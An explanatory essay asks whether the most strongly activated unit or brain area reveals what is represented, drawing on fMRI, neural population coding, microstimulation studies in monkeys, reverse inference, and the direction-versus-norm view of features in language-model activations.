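# Does the most strongly activated representation show what is represented?

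## What it means to infer content from the strongest activation

Researchers who study brains or artificial neural networks often decide what a system represents by finding the part that responds most. In human vision, for example, the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to any other kind of picture tested. The nearby parahippocampal place area responds more strongly to houses and landscapes. Suppose a person looks at a picture while a scanner measures their BOLD signal, an indirect measure of neural activity based on blood oxygen. If the signal rises in the face area and barely changes in the place area, an observer who cannot see the picture concludes that the person is seeing a face.

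*Activation* is the size of a response, whether that is a neuron's firing rate, the BOLD signal of a brain area, or the numerical output of a unit in an artificial network. *Content* is what a state represents, such as a face or leftward motion. The observer has made a *strongest-activation inference* by concluding from "this responds most" that "this is the content" or "this is what the person experiences".

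The guess may well be right, but the evidence for it comes from researchers showing people faces and finding a large response. The observer instead starts from a large response and infers a face, and will be wrong if something else raised the response. Imagining a face also raises it. MIT News reported that Kathleen O'Craven and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people who either looked at faces and places or only pictured them, and the two activities produced very similar patterns of response. The observer could conclude only that the person has a face in mind, but that is a different conclusion from the original guess.

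### Three claims that share one form

The most modest version of the inference is that the strongest response shows what the brain represents. It leaves open whether the person notices anything.

A bolder version of the inference concerns awareness, a person's conscious experience of a stimulus. The best-known evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture and the person's experience switches between them although neither picture changes. In 1998, Tong and colleagues showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. Activity in the face area rose when the face became dominant, and activity in the place area rose when the house did. *Approaches to content-selectivity in human neuroimaging and their problems* accepts as plausible that awareness increases activity in such areas, but describes several limits. The method works only for the few kinds of picture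 that have a large, selective area of their own, and it cannot test whether the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also receives the sensory content when a stimulus reaches awareness. Other researchers have long questioned how selective the two areas are. Even if awareness of a face raises the response, the response could also rise without awareness.

The same reasoning appears in work on artificial networks, where the claim is that the strongest response shows what a trained network represents or uses. Such a network consists of *layers* of simple *units*. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it into a single number, its activation. A researcher who finds that pictures of dogs activate one unit more strongly than anything else does may label it a dog unit. We can ask whether that label is correct without settling whether the network is aware of anything. Representing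 and using are also different, since a unit might respond to dogs without affecting the network's output.

### What "strongest" can refer to

"Strongest" becomes ambiguous with as few as three measurements. It seems clear in the scanner example because there are only two areas and one is more active. But suppose three voxels (the smallest volumes of brain tissue that a scan measures separately) have activations of 4, 3 and 3. Suppose also that faces drive only the first voxel, while houses drive the second and third equally.

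If "strongest" means the most active unit or region, the first voxel is the strongest and the answer is a face. It may instead mean the strongest of several competing patterns. One common way to measure a pattern's strength is to scale the pattern to a length of one, multiply each entry by the corresponding measured activation, and add up the results. The face pattern (1, 0, 0) then scores 4 and the house pattern, roughly (0, 0.71, 0.71), scores about 4.2, so the answer is a house. If the analyst averaged the voxels in each group instead, the face would score 4 and the house 3, so the answer would be a face again. The same measurements can therefore give different answers, depending on how the analyst compares them.

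"Strongest" can also describe the response as a whole. The list (4, 3, 3) is an *activation vector*, which treats the activations of many units or voxels at one moment as an arrow with a direction and a length. Its length, or *norm*, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here about 5.8. Moving the 4 to the last place gives (3, 3, 4), which has the same norm even though a different voxel now has the highest activation. A large norm therefore doesn't show which voxel or pattern leads.

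### Direction and norm

Consider another vector, (1, 2, 2). Its squared entries add up to 9, so its norm is 3. Doubling every entry gives (2, 4, 4), with a norm of 6. If each vector is now divided by its own norm, both become (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), so the arrow has become twice as long and still points the same way. The vector (2, 1, 2), by contrast, has the original norm of 3 but points about 27 degrees away. Any activation vector *x* other than zero splits up in this manner:

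*x* = ‖*x*‖ · *u*

where ‖*x*‖ is the norm and *u* is a vector of length one that gives the direction.

A common working assumption is that a vector's direction determines what it represents and its norm determines how strongly. On this view, (1, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 4) represent the same thing, the second more strongly, while (2, 1, 2) represents something else. The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger has applied the same distinction to recordings of human brain activity. In research on artificial networks, the assumption comes from the idea of a *feature*, a direction in a network's activation space that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) says that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of their vectors. Researchers now search for these vectors automatically, often with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks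 trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features.

Chris Olah stated the conditions in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team. Features must combine by addition, and a more intense version of a feature must be a longer vector in the same direction, so a change in meaning requires a change in direction. Olah was not confident that the definition would last, and the team asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

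His conditions apply to each feature separately, which complicates the popular version of the assumption. Suppose a face feature lies along the first axis and a house feature along the second. The vector (1, 3) then represents a faint face and a strong house. Tripling only the face feature gives (3, 3), which increases the norm from about 3.2 to 4.2 but also turns the vector by about 27 degrees. So a change in the intensity of one feature appears largely as a change in the direction of the whole vector. The vector's norm tracks intensity cleanly only when there is a single feature, or when all the features grow and shrink in proportion.

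A feature may also need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) makes this claim in its title, and earlier work on small networks found inputs arranged in circles and lattices. Olah's notes allow for such shapes. If a network placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days would form one continuous feature, in which the angle would represent the time and the distance from zero would represent the intensity.

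Two recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether trained networks behave this way. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activation vectors of seven language models. Probes given only a vector's direction did about as well as probes given the full vector, while probes given only its norm stayed near chance. This is good evidence for the half of the assumption about content, at least for these properties. It provides little evidence about the other half, which concerns strength, because the probes only classified texts and did not estimate how strongly a property was present.

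Aparin and Gaintseva also *steered* the models by turning their activation vectors towards a concept's direction while the models were running. With the sharpest turn, letting the norm grow by a fifth lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the concept itself changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either turned each vector in a random direction or rescaled it, using Pythia, a family of small open language models. They chose the angle and the scaling factor so that both changes moved the vector the same distance. At the smallest distance, turning raised the model's prediction error by 0.368, while rescaling raised it by only 0.009. Rescaling did more harm on a grammar test, which measured how often the model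 preferred sentences such as "the dogs run" to "the dogs runs". The undisturbed model did so 89.5% of the time. At a distance of roughly a quarter of a typical vector's length, rescaling cut this to 69.1%, and turning only to 87.9%.

The experiment shows that changing the norm disrupts the computation, but it doesn't show that the norm has grammatical content. A random turn in a space of 1,024 dimensions runs almost at right angles to any one feature, so it could leave a feature for singular and plural nearly intact even if that feature is a direction. Vardhan and Teja also found a different pattern in models with another method of normalisation, the step that rescales vectors inside the network. Neuroscientists already have terms for discussing whether something that affects a computation also has content.

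### Correlation, information and use

A response *correlates* with a content if it tends to be larger, or smaller, when that content is present. The face area's response easily meets this standard for faces. A response *carries information* about a content if someone who knows only the response can tell better than chance whether the content was present. Neither standard depends only on how strong the response is. Two objects may produce the same average activation in an area but different patterns across its voxels, which a trained classifier can distinguish. A reliable difference between averages may also be of little help in identifying the content on a single occasion if the responses vary a lot.

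The third standard is *use*, which requires the rest of the system to do something with the response. deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, separate it from the other standards with a thought experiment. Two neurons in an area that handles visual motion respond identically to every stimulus, but one has no axon, the fibre through which a neuron passes its signal on. Any measure of correlation with the stimulus, or of information about it, gives both neurons the same score. But the neuron without an axon represents motion only to the scientist recording from it. If each neuron has some random noise of its own, the difference may show up in behaviour, which will vary with the connected neuron's noise but not with the other's. If even the noise is identical, the neurons can be told apart only by intervening to change each one's signal and seeing what else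 changes.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, argue that much of neuroscience overlooks this distinction. A neuron may fire vigorously whenever an object appears, but if its firing rate never influences any other process, that rate is no part of the brain's code for the object. The timing of its spikes might carry the message instead. They make the same complaint about decoding, the prediction of a stimulus from measured activation with a trained classifier. A classifier can combine signals from the whole of the primary visual cortex, whereas a neuron at the next stage receives input from only a small region of it. The scientist may be reading a pattern that no part of the brain is in a position to read.

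An experiment by Williams and colleagues, which de-Wit and colleagues discuss, suggests that a brain area can hold information that doesn't affect a person's answer. A classifier could tell which of three kinds of shape a person was viewing from activity in any of several visual areas. But its mistakes tended to match the person's own only in the lateral occipital cortex, so the information in the other areas apparently had no bearing on the answer. This is still correlation, though a more informative kind, and de-Wit and colleagues want experiments that trace which aspect of activity in one area drives activity in the next.

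Being used by a system is not enough to make a signal a representation. deCharms and Zador imagine a neuron that keeps a circuit synchronized by firing at a steady ten spikes a second. The circuit fails without it, but its firing never varies with what the animal senses or does, so it carries no content. They count the neuron as part of the computation but not of the representation, which they say requires both content and function. The norm of a language model's activation vectors may be a similar case. Aparin and Gaintseva found that it revealed almost nothing about the concepts they tested, but that altering it changed how well the models performed.

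The amount of evidence an observer at the scanner needs depends on the conclusion. The observer can guess what the person is looking at if the face area's response carries information about it, even if the rest of the brain doesn't use that response. de-Wit and colleagues accept this use of brain imaging, for instance when doctors try to find out whether a patient in a coma is conscious. To claim that the response is how the brain represents a face, the observer would need evidence that the rest of the brain uses it. A claim about awareness also needs some link to the person's experience, usually a report. Artificial networks offer one practical advantage here, since a researcher can set any activation to any value and run the network again.

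## How a population of neurons signals a value

Many neurons in the visual system respond to moving objects. Each one fires most for one direction of motion, its *preferred direction*, and less for others. A neuron's *tuning curve* gives its average response to every direction. The curve is usually broad, so a single moving object makes many neurons fire at once. Estimating the direction from the firing requires combining their responses. The strongest-activation inference is one way to do this, and we can calculate how much information it discards.

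### Winner-take-all, vector average and maximum likelihood

Suppose three neurons have preferred directions of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and fire 20, 38 and 32 spikes while an object moves past. Let *r*ᵢ be the number of spikes from neuron *i* and *θ*ᵢ its preferred direction.

The *winner-take-all* rule picks the preferred direction of the most active neuron:

estimate = *θ*ₖ, where *r*ₖ is the largest response

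Here the estimate is 30 degrees. It would still be 30 degrees if one of the other two neurons had fired 37 spikes and the other none, because the rule depends only on which neuron fired most.

The *vector average* uses every response. Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s to read the direction of a monkey's arm movement from neurons in its motor cortex. Each neuron contributes an arrow that points in its preferred direction and is as long as its response. The estimate is the direction of their sum:

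estimate = direction of Σᵢ *r*ᵢ (cos *θ*ᵢ, sin *θ*ᵢ)

These arrows lie in the plane in which the object moves, unlike an activation vector, which has one entry per neuron. In the example, the horizontal parts add up to 20 + 32.9 + 16 = 68.9 and the vertical parts to 0 + 19 + 27.7 = 46.7, so the sum of the arrows points at about 34 degrees.

*Maximum likelihood* picks the direction that would make the observed responses most probable. It requires more knowledge than the other rules: the tuning curve *f*ᵢ(*θ*) of every neuron, and how much the responses vary when the same stimulus returns. A common assumption is that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the neurons also vary independently, the rule is:

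estimate = the *θ* that maximises Σᵢ [*r*ᵢ ln *f*ᵢ(*θ*) − *f*ᵢ(*θ*)]

If each tuning curve is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with a standard deviation of 30 degrees and a peak of 40 spikes, motion at 30 degrees would produce 24, 40 and 24 spikes on average. The outer neurons fired 20 and 32, so the true direction is probably above 30 degrees, toward 60. Motion at 34 degrees would produce about 21, 40 and 27 spikes, and motion at 37 degrees about 19, 39 and 30. The likelihood is greatest at roughly 37 degrees. The vector average is lower because the sample has no neuron that prefers 90 degrees. Such a neuron would have fired about eight spikes and raised the average.

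All three rules give 30 degrees if the counts are 24, 40 and 24. Winner-take-all gives nearly the same answer as the other rules when there is little noise, the preferred directions are closely spaced, and the responses form a single symmetrical hump. The vector average and maximum likelihood agree exactly if the neurons cover all directions evenly and their tuning curves have the form *A* exp(*κ* cos(*θ* − *θ*ᵢ)), a circular analogue of the Gaussian. The expected total number of spikes is then the same for every direction, so the likelihood depends only on Σᵢ *r*ᵢ cos(*θ* − *θ*ᵢ), which is greatest in the direction of the vector sum.

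Winner-take-all and the vector average give different answers when the responses form two peaks. If neurons that prefer 0 degrees fire 40 spikes and neurons that prefer 120 degrees fire 30, winner-take-all gives 0 degrees. The vector average gives 46 degrees, a direction that none of the active neurons prefers.

### Fine discrimination depends on slope

Suppose we already know that an object is moving at about 37 degrees and want to detect a turn of a degree or two. The most active neuron is nearly useless for this because it is close to the top of its tuning curve, where the curve is almost flat, so a small turn hardly changes its firing. The same turn noticeably changes the firing of a neuron on the steep part of its curve.

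To make this precise, let the direction change by a small amount *δ*. A neuron's mean count changes by *f*′(*θ*)*δ*, where *f*′ is the slope of the tuning curve. For Poisson firing, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of *f*(*θ*). Dividing the change by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives *δ*² multiplied by

*J*(*θ*) = *f*′(*θ*)² / *f*(*θ*)

This quantity is the *Fisher information*, *J*. It adds up across neurons that vary independently, and the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate cannot be smaller than 1/√*J*.

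For a Gaussian tuning curve with peak *A* and standard deviation *σ*, and no firing in the absence of a suitable stimulus, the slope at a distance *x* from the peak is −(*x*/*σ*²)*f*. Substituting this into the formula gives

*J* = (*A*/*σ*⁴) *x*² exp(−*x*²/2*σ*²)

The information is zero at the peak, where *x* = 0. It is greatest at *x* = √2 *σ*, about 1.41 standard deviations from the peak, where the neuron fires at 1/e, or about 37%, of its maximum. The curve is steepest at one standard deviation, but the firing is less variable a little further out, which more than makes up for the gentler slope.

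Here is what the formula gives for the three neurons when the true direction is 37 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Spikes fired | Average for motion at 37° | Share of Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 | 19 | 59% |
| 30° | 38 | 39 | 4% |
| 60° | 32 | 30 | 36% |

The least active neuron provides more than half of the information, and the most active one provides almost none. An estimate that uses the neurons together has a standard deviation of about 4.3 degrees at best. James Haxby's work on voxel patterns suggests that weakly responding voxels in brain scans may also carry information about objects.

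### How noise changes which stimulus a neuron encodes best

It would be a mistake to conclude that the peak of a tuning curve is unimportant. Fisher information measures how well a neuron separates neighbouring directions, and often we don't know even roughly what the stimulus is. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, therefore used a measure that takes every possible stimulus into account. For each response *r*, they calculated how much it reduces uncertainty about the stimulus:

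*i*(*r*) = *H*[Θ] − *H*[Θ | *r*]

Here *H*[Θ] is the entropy, or uncertainty, before anyone sees the response, and *H*[Θ | *r*] is the entropy that remains afterwards. They then averaged *i*(*r*) over the responses each stimulus evokes. A stimulus has a high average if it tends to produce responses that few other stimuli produce.

By this measure, a simulated neuron with a Gaussian tuning curve (standard deviation 30 degrees) best encoded stimuli 37 degrees either side of its peak when noise was low. Dividing the squared slope of the tuning curve by the Poisson variance would put the best point at 42 degrees. The results differ because the standard deviation of the simulated noise rises linearly with the firing rate, starting from a fixed background level. Dividing the squared slope by the variance of that noise puts the best point at 1.23 tuning-curve standard deviations from the peak, or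 37 degrees, so the measure and the slope calculation agree when noise is low.

With four times as much noise, Fisher information no longer identified the stimulus that the neuron encoded best. That stimulus was at the peak of the neuron's tuning curve, where Fisher information is zero. Medium responses had become ambiguous because noise could have raised them from a lower level or lowered them from a higher one, but a very high response could only have come from a stimulus near the peak. Low responses were uninformative at either noise level because any stimulus far from the preferred one could produce them.

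Butts and Goldman found the same shift when they used measurements from real neurons. An average neuron in the primary visual cortex, which fired 39 spikes at its peak, was noisy enough that it best encoded the stimulus at its peak. A neuron with three times the firing rate had less noise relative to its response and best encoded stimuli on the slopes, though it encoded the peak almost as well. This gives some support to the usual practice of labelling a patch of visual cortex by the orientation that activates it most.

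The result also depends on what the observer needs to distinguish. When the simulated task was to separate two directions only six degrees apart, the slopes were best at every noise level, including one four times the level that had favoured the peak. The peak was best for separating opposite directions, because one direction then produced strong firing and the other only background firing.

Adding neurons also favours the slopes of the tuning curve over the peak. Crickets have four neurons that signal wind direction, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. For one of these neurons considered alone, Butts and Goldman found that tripling the measured noise moved the best-encoded direction to the peak. When they calculated what the neuron adds to the other three, the move took five times the measured noise, because pooling the neurons averages out some of the noise. A large area of cortex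 could average out much more, but only to the extent that its neurons' noise is independent.

### Testing the rules with electrical stimulation

A scientist can apply any of these rules to a recording, whether or not the brain does anything similar. To find out how the brain combines the responses, experimenters have to alter them and see how an animal's judgements change.

In the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion, neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions, so a weak current can activate a small group with roughly one preference. In *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992) stimulated such a group while rhesus monkeys judged the direction of a noisy display of moving dots. A current of 10 microamperes, applied on a random half of the trials, made the monkeys choose the group's preferred direction more often.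 They earned a reward only for reporting the dots correctly, so they had no incentive to favour that direction. At 80 microamperes, the bias disappeared rather than growing, and performance fell, perhaps because the current had spread to neurons with other preferences. Cicmil and Krug (2015) review this line of work in *Playing the electric light orchestra*.

These experiments show that the brain uses activity in MT to judge motion, but a shift towards the stimulated direction fits both winner-take-all and vector averaging. In *Integration across directions in dynamic random dot displays*, Zohary, Scase and Braddick describe winner-take-all and vector summation as the two main proposals for how the brain reads direction from such neurons. Telling them apart requires two signals that point in clearly different directions, like the two humps in the earlier example.

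In *Neural Mechanisms for Forming a Perceptual Decision* (1994), C. Daniel Salzman and William Newsome showed monkeys dots moving in one direction while a current of 10 microamperes activated neurons that preferred another. The monkeys then chose among eight directions, 45 degrees apart. They tended to choose either the direction of the dots or the direction preferred by the stimulated neurons, even though another option often lay between the two. Salzman and Newsome concluded that the monkeys were choosing the direction with the largest signal in area MT. Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that the brain itself uses a strongest-activation rule.

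In *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction*, Nichols and Newsome (2002) let monkeys report any direction of motion, rather than choose from fixed options, by looking at the matching point on a ring around the display. According to Liu and Wang (2008), in *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment*, 80% of the dots moved together in one of eight directions, which made the motion easy to see. On some trials, the experimenters stimulated MT while the dots were moving.

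Nichols and Newsome summarised the answers with an index called *R*. They found the median answer when the monkeys saw coherent motion without stimulation, and the median when stimulation accompanied dots with no overall direction. These two medians form the edges of a wedge. *R* is the proportion of answers to the combined signals that fall inside the wedge, divided by 0.5. If the monkeys average the signals, nearly every answer falls inside and *R* is close to 2. If they follow only one signal each time, the answers scatter around the two edges, so about half fall inside and *R* is close to 1.

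The monkeys' answers showed that neurons with preferred directions up to 140 degrees apart could jointly influence a judgement, which a pure winner-take-all rule doesn't allow. When the directions were nearly opposite, one signal tended to determine the judgement. At intermediate angles, *R* lay between 1 and 2.

### Angle, task and competition between neurons

Differences in stimulation probably don't explain why the two experiments' results differed. Salzman and Newsome used 10 microamperes for one second, and Nichols and Newsome used 10 or 25 microamperes for one or one and a half seconds. Cicmil and Krug suggest two other factors, the task and the angle between the signals. In their account, winner-take-all fits the results when the signals are more than about 135 degrees apart, or when the animal has to choose between two opposing categories. Averaging fits the results when the angle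 is smaller and the animal can answer freely. It also fits experiments in which monkeys follow a moving target with their eyes.

The angle has better support because Nichols and Newsome found both patterns within a single task. The effect of the task is less certain. Salzman and Newsome's monkeys had eight options rather than two opposing ones, so they could often have picked an intermediate direction. Having to choose one of a few options may still make the brain more likely to settle on a single signal. A direct test would present the same two signals to the same animal and vary only how it can answer.

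Liu and Wang propose a mechanism that could produce both patterns. They simulated 2,048 excitatory neurons, which were arranged in a ring by preferred direction and received the visual and electrical signals from MT. Neurons with similar preferences excited each other, while 512 inhibitory neurons suppressed activity around the whole ring. Two signals close together merged into one hump of activity. When the signals were far apart, they formed separate humps, and usually one grew until it suppressed the other. Competition between signals is also central to some theories of consciousness.

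Liu and Wang read the direction from the ring with a vector average at every angle. The model still showed winner-take-all behaviour, because usually only one hump of activity was left when the direction was read. So when a monkey reports one of two signals, we can't infer that its brain looks for the most active neuron. Liu and Wang also considered a readout that picked the most active neuron, but it always gave a direction close to one of the two signals, which didn't match the monkeys' answers. With the vector average, the model averaged the two signals on some trials at intermediate angles and picked one on others. Averaging accounted for more than 80% of trials at 80 degrees of separation but fewer than 10% beyond 100 degrees.

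The model shows that one circuit could behave in both ways, but it is weak evidence that the brain contains such a circuit, because Liu and Wang adjusted its settings to match the monkeys' behaviour and Nichols and Newsome had not recorded any neurons. Experimenters could test the model by doubling the viewing time to two seconds, which it predicts would make winner-take-all more common because one hump would have longer to suppress the other.

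The effect of stimulation also depends on the brain area. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, stimulating MT shifted monkeys' choices to a direction midway between that of the dots and the preferred direction of the stimulated neurons. Stimulating part of the prefrontal cortex made them report one direction on some trials and the other on the rest. We would expect this if MT supplies signals that later stages can still combine, while prefrontal activity is closer to a final choice.

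A signal that doesn't determine the choice may still affect the decision. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready. Stimulating neurons in MT sped up choices of the direction those neurons preferred and slowed choices of the opposite direction. The stimulation could therefore delay a decision even when the monkey chose the opposite direction.

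## What the size of a brain-imaging signal shows

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so much of what they know about activation in the healthy human brain comes from functional MRI (fMRI). A typical published image shows a few coloured patches on a grey brain, with a table listing the strongest point in each patch. The colours come from a process that starts with blood flow and goes through several calculations. A large neural response can be lost at almost any stage, so the colours don't necessarily show how active each part of the brain was.

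### What the BOLD signal measures

Neurons use more energy when they become more active, and within a few seconds nearby blood vessels deliver more oxygenated blood than the tissue needs. Oxygenated and deoxygenated blood have different magnetic properties, so the scanner detects this change as the BOLD signal. A voxel is usually about three millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, whose contributions the scanner can't separate.

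The signal also combines different kinds of activity. A neuron receives input from other neurons and sends output by firing spikes. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues recorded the electrical effects of both in the visual cortex of monkeys while measuring the BOLD signal. Logothetis (2012) describes the results in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, which reprints parts of his 2008 article in *Nature*. Slow electrical fluctuations, which reflect input and local processing, predicted the BOLD signal slightly better than spikes did. In the decisive cases, the neurons did not fire at all, but the slow fluctuations and the BOLD response were as strong as ever. An area can therefore look highly active while sending little output to the rest of the brain.

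Inhibition also makes the BOLD signal harder to interpret. If the excitation and inhibition reaching an area's neurons increase in proportion, the area uses more energy and its BOLD signal may rise, even though its output hardly changes. If inhibition outweighs excitation, energy use and the BOLD signal may rise or fall. In one part of the cat's auditory system, inhibition increased energy use while the neurons fired less. In the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the BOLD signal fell along with firing.

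The size of the signal also depends on how many neurons are active. Suppose, as a simplification, that the BOLD signal tracked the total number of extra spikes. If 100 neurons each fired 50 extra spikes in response to a particular face, the total would be 5,000. If 10,000 neurons each fired one extra spike because the person had become more alert, the total would be 10,000. Alertness would produce twice the signal, although only the smaller group carries information about the face. Logothetis warns that when few neurons represent something, the widespread effects of arousal, attention and motivation may dominate the signal.

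Logothetis concludes that the size of the BOLD signal cannot accurately measure differences between brain areas, or between tasks within one area. Better scanners are unlikely to help, because the problem lies in how the brain's circuits work. In a passage from his 2008 article that Bownds (2008) quotes in *Strengths and Limits of fMRI studies on the brain*, he denies that fMRI will ever be a "mind reader" but also rejects the charge that it is a worthless "neophrenology".

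### How a difference becomes a peak

A single BOLD measurement means little by itself, so researchers compare two conditions. Suppose the signal in area A rises 3.0% above its resting level when people read sentences and 2.9% when they look at meaningless shapes. In area B it rises 0.5% for sentences and 0.1% for shapes. Subtracting the shapes condition leaves 0.1 percentage points in A and 0.4 in B, so B looks more active on the resulting map even though A's response to sentences was six times as large. Subtraction removes whatever the two conditions have in common. It also assumes that reading adds to the processing involved in viewing shapes without changing that processing, which may be false.

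Most researchers *smooth* the data before making the comparison, replacing each voxel's signal with a weighted average of its own signal and its neighbours'. This reduces noise and makes it easier to combine data from different people's brains. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* that when the smoothing kernel (the region averaged over) is two voxels wide, more than 90% of the smoothed signal at a voxel comes from its neighbours.

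Smoothing can also move a peak into inactive tissue. A Gaussian kernel merges the signals from two equally active points into one peak halfway between them if the points are no more than two of the kernel's standard deviations apart. Researchers have traditionally used kernels 8 to 10 millimetres wide at half their height. An 8-millimetre kernel has a standard deviation of 3.4 millimetres, so two points 6 millimetres apart would produce a single peak in the inactive tissue between them. In a high-resolution scan, Stelzer and colleagues found that smoothing by only one millimetre could create apparent activation in anatomically impossible places.

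A statistical test then compares the average difference with how much it varies. For *n* people whose differences have mean *d* and standard deviation *s*, the usual statistic is

*t* = *d* / (*s*/√*n*)

Suppose 16 people take part. In area B, the mean difference is 0.4 points and the standard deviation is also 0.4, so *t* is 4. In a third area, C, the mean difference is 1.0 but the standard deviation is 1.6, so *t* is only 2.5. With a threshold of 3.7, B appears on the map and C doesn't, although the mean difference in C is two and a half times as large. If the colours represent *t*, as they often do, the brightest point is where the difference was most reliable.

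The threshold has to be strict because a scan of the whole brain may contain about 50,000 voxels. If none of them responded to the task, a test with a 5% error rate would still mark about 2,500 as active. Many researchers therefore accept only clusters of neighbouring voxels above a certain size, which removes small activations however intense they are. In a simulation by Stelzer and colleagues, with data smoothed over four voxels, a cluster needed about 80 voxels to be significant. They estimate that 50 to 100 voxels contain 50 to 100 million neurons.

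Averaging across people is also a problem because the group map favours places where their activations overlap, although each person may depend on other areas as well. The group map can also show activation that many of them lack. When Stelzer and colleagues simulated 20 people, the group result could be highly significant even if half of them had no effect at that location. They also note that the height and position of a peak vary considerably with the choice and order of processing steps.

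The grey areas of the map are just as easy to misread. Stelzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues scanned a few people for 100 runs each during a simple visual task. With the usual five to ten runs, the map showed only scattered activations. With all 100, between 70% and 90% of voxels were significantly active, and the percentage was still rising. This is strong evidence that grey voxels often respond too weakly for an ordinary experiment to detect. It doesn't show that all these voxels contribute to the task, since even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant with enough data.

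### Less active areas and the defence of localization

In *The New Phrenology* (2001), William Uttal accepted that the brain has highly specialized parts but argued that researchers should not assign high-level cognitive functions to particular regions. Joseph Dumit's *Picturing Personhood* (2004) also questioned how people interpret brain scans. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Cautions About Jumping on the Brain-Scan Bandwagon* summarizes their criticisms. An area may become active because another, less active area has stopped inhibiting it, and that less active area may matter as much or more. An area may also need more glucose because its neurons work less efficiently. The colour scale can also make a contrast look larger or smaller than it is.

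Logothetis's examples of inhibition make the point about less active areas plausible, but they don't show that it holds for any particular map. To find out which of two areas matters more to a task, researchers would need to disrupt or stimulate each one and measure the effect on performance.

Uttal also argued that psychologists haven't defined mental processes well enough to locate them, and that faulty statistics and differences between brains undermine the maps. Defenders of localization reply that behaviour places at least weak limits on which processes a task can involve. They add that imaging researchers already acknowledge the differences between brains, and that Uttal misrepresented some of the methods. These replies weaken his general case against localization, but they don't show that the most active area is the most important one.

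In *Divide and conquer* (2006), Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher defend a method that avoids several problems with group maps. Researchers first run a *functional localizer*, a short scan that finds the relevant area in each person. They then test their hypothesis in that area with separate data. Epstein and Kanwisher used this method to study the parahippocampal place area. They located it by comparing responses to scenes with responses to faces and objects, then showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms without furniture, and the furniture rearranged at random. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, which suggests that the area responds to the layout of a space rather than the number of objects in it.

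Separate data matter because choosing the strongest voxel exaggerates its measured response. If 100 voxels have no real effect and each is measured with independent noise that has a standard deviation of one, the largest measurement will be about 2.5 on average. A researcher who picks that voxel and reports its response from the same scan, a practice Saxe and colleagues call "voxel-sniffing", will show a large effect that doesn't exist. In a second scan, the same voxel's response will be zero on average.

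Localizers can also reveal small differences that a whole-brain analysis misses. Three neighbouring visual areas respond strongly to photographs of human bodies. Only one of them, the right extrastriate body area, responded slightly more to body parts seen from another person's viewpoint than from one's own. Laboratories in Wales and the United States both found this difference using localizers, but a whole-brain analysis of 12 people did not detect it.

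Saxe and colleagues accept that the border of an activation depends on the chosen threshold, and compare such areas to Mount Fuji, which has a useful name but no exact edge. They argue that some areas, including the fusiform face area, still have quite sharp boundaries. Their localizer method deals well with differences between people and with biased selection. But it usually selects voxels because they respond strongly, so it can leave out the weakly responding voxels that Haxby studied in 2001.

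### Reverse inference and Broca's area

Even when researchers have located an area accurately, they still have to decide what its activation means. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack calls inferring a mental process from activity in a brain area a *reverse inference*. An example is the observer's guess, from activity in the face area, that someone was seeing a face. Such an inference is certain only if nothing else activates the area.

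One of Poldrack's examples is an inference from the size of a response. Researchers scanned rats that were suckling pups or receiving cocaine. The striatum, which other studies had linked to reward, was more active during suckling, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". But the striatum may respond to other differences between the two situations. Even if it responded only to reward, a larger signal would not necessarily mean a greater reward, for the reasons Logothetis gives.

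Bayes' rule shows how much a reverse inference can establish. Let *L* mean that a task involves language and *A* that an area is active. Then

P(*L* | *A*) = P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) / [P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) + P(*A* | not *L*) P(not *L*)]

Here P(*L*) is the *prior*, the probability that the task involves language before anyone sees the scan. The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × P(*A* | *L*) / P(*A* | not *L*)

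The last ratio is the *Bayes factor*. It measures *selectivity*, or how much more often the area is active with language than without it.

Poldrack estimated this ratio for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. He used the BrainMap database, which then contained 3,222 comparisons between conditions from 749 papers, and counted how many comparisons showed activation within a 20-millimetre cube in the area.

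| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%), so more than half of the activations in the table came from comparisons that did not involve language. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, and by a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence. Activation would raise the probability that a comparison involved language from 50% to 69%, or from 20% to 36%, depending on the prior.

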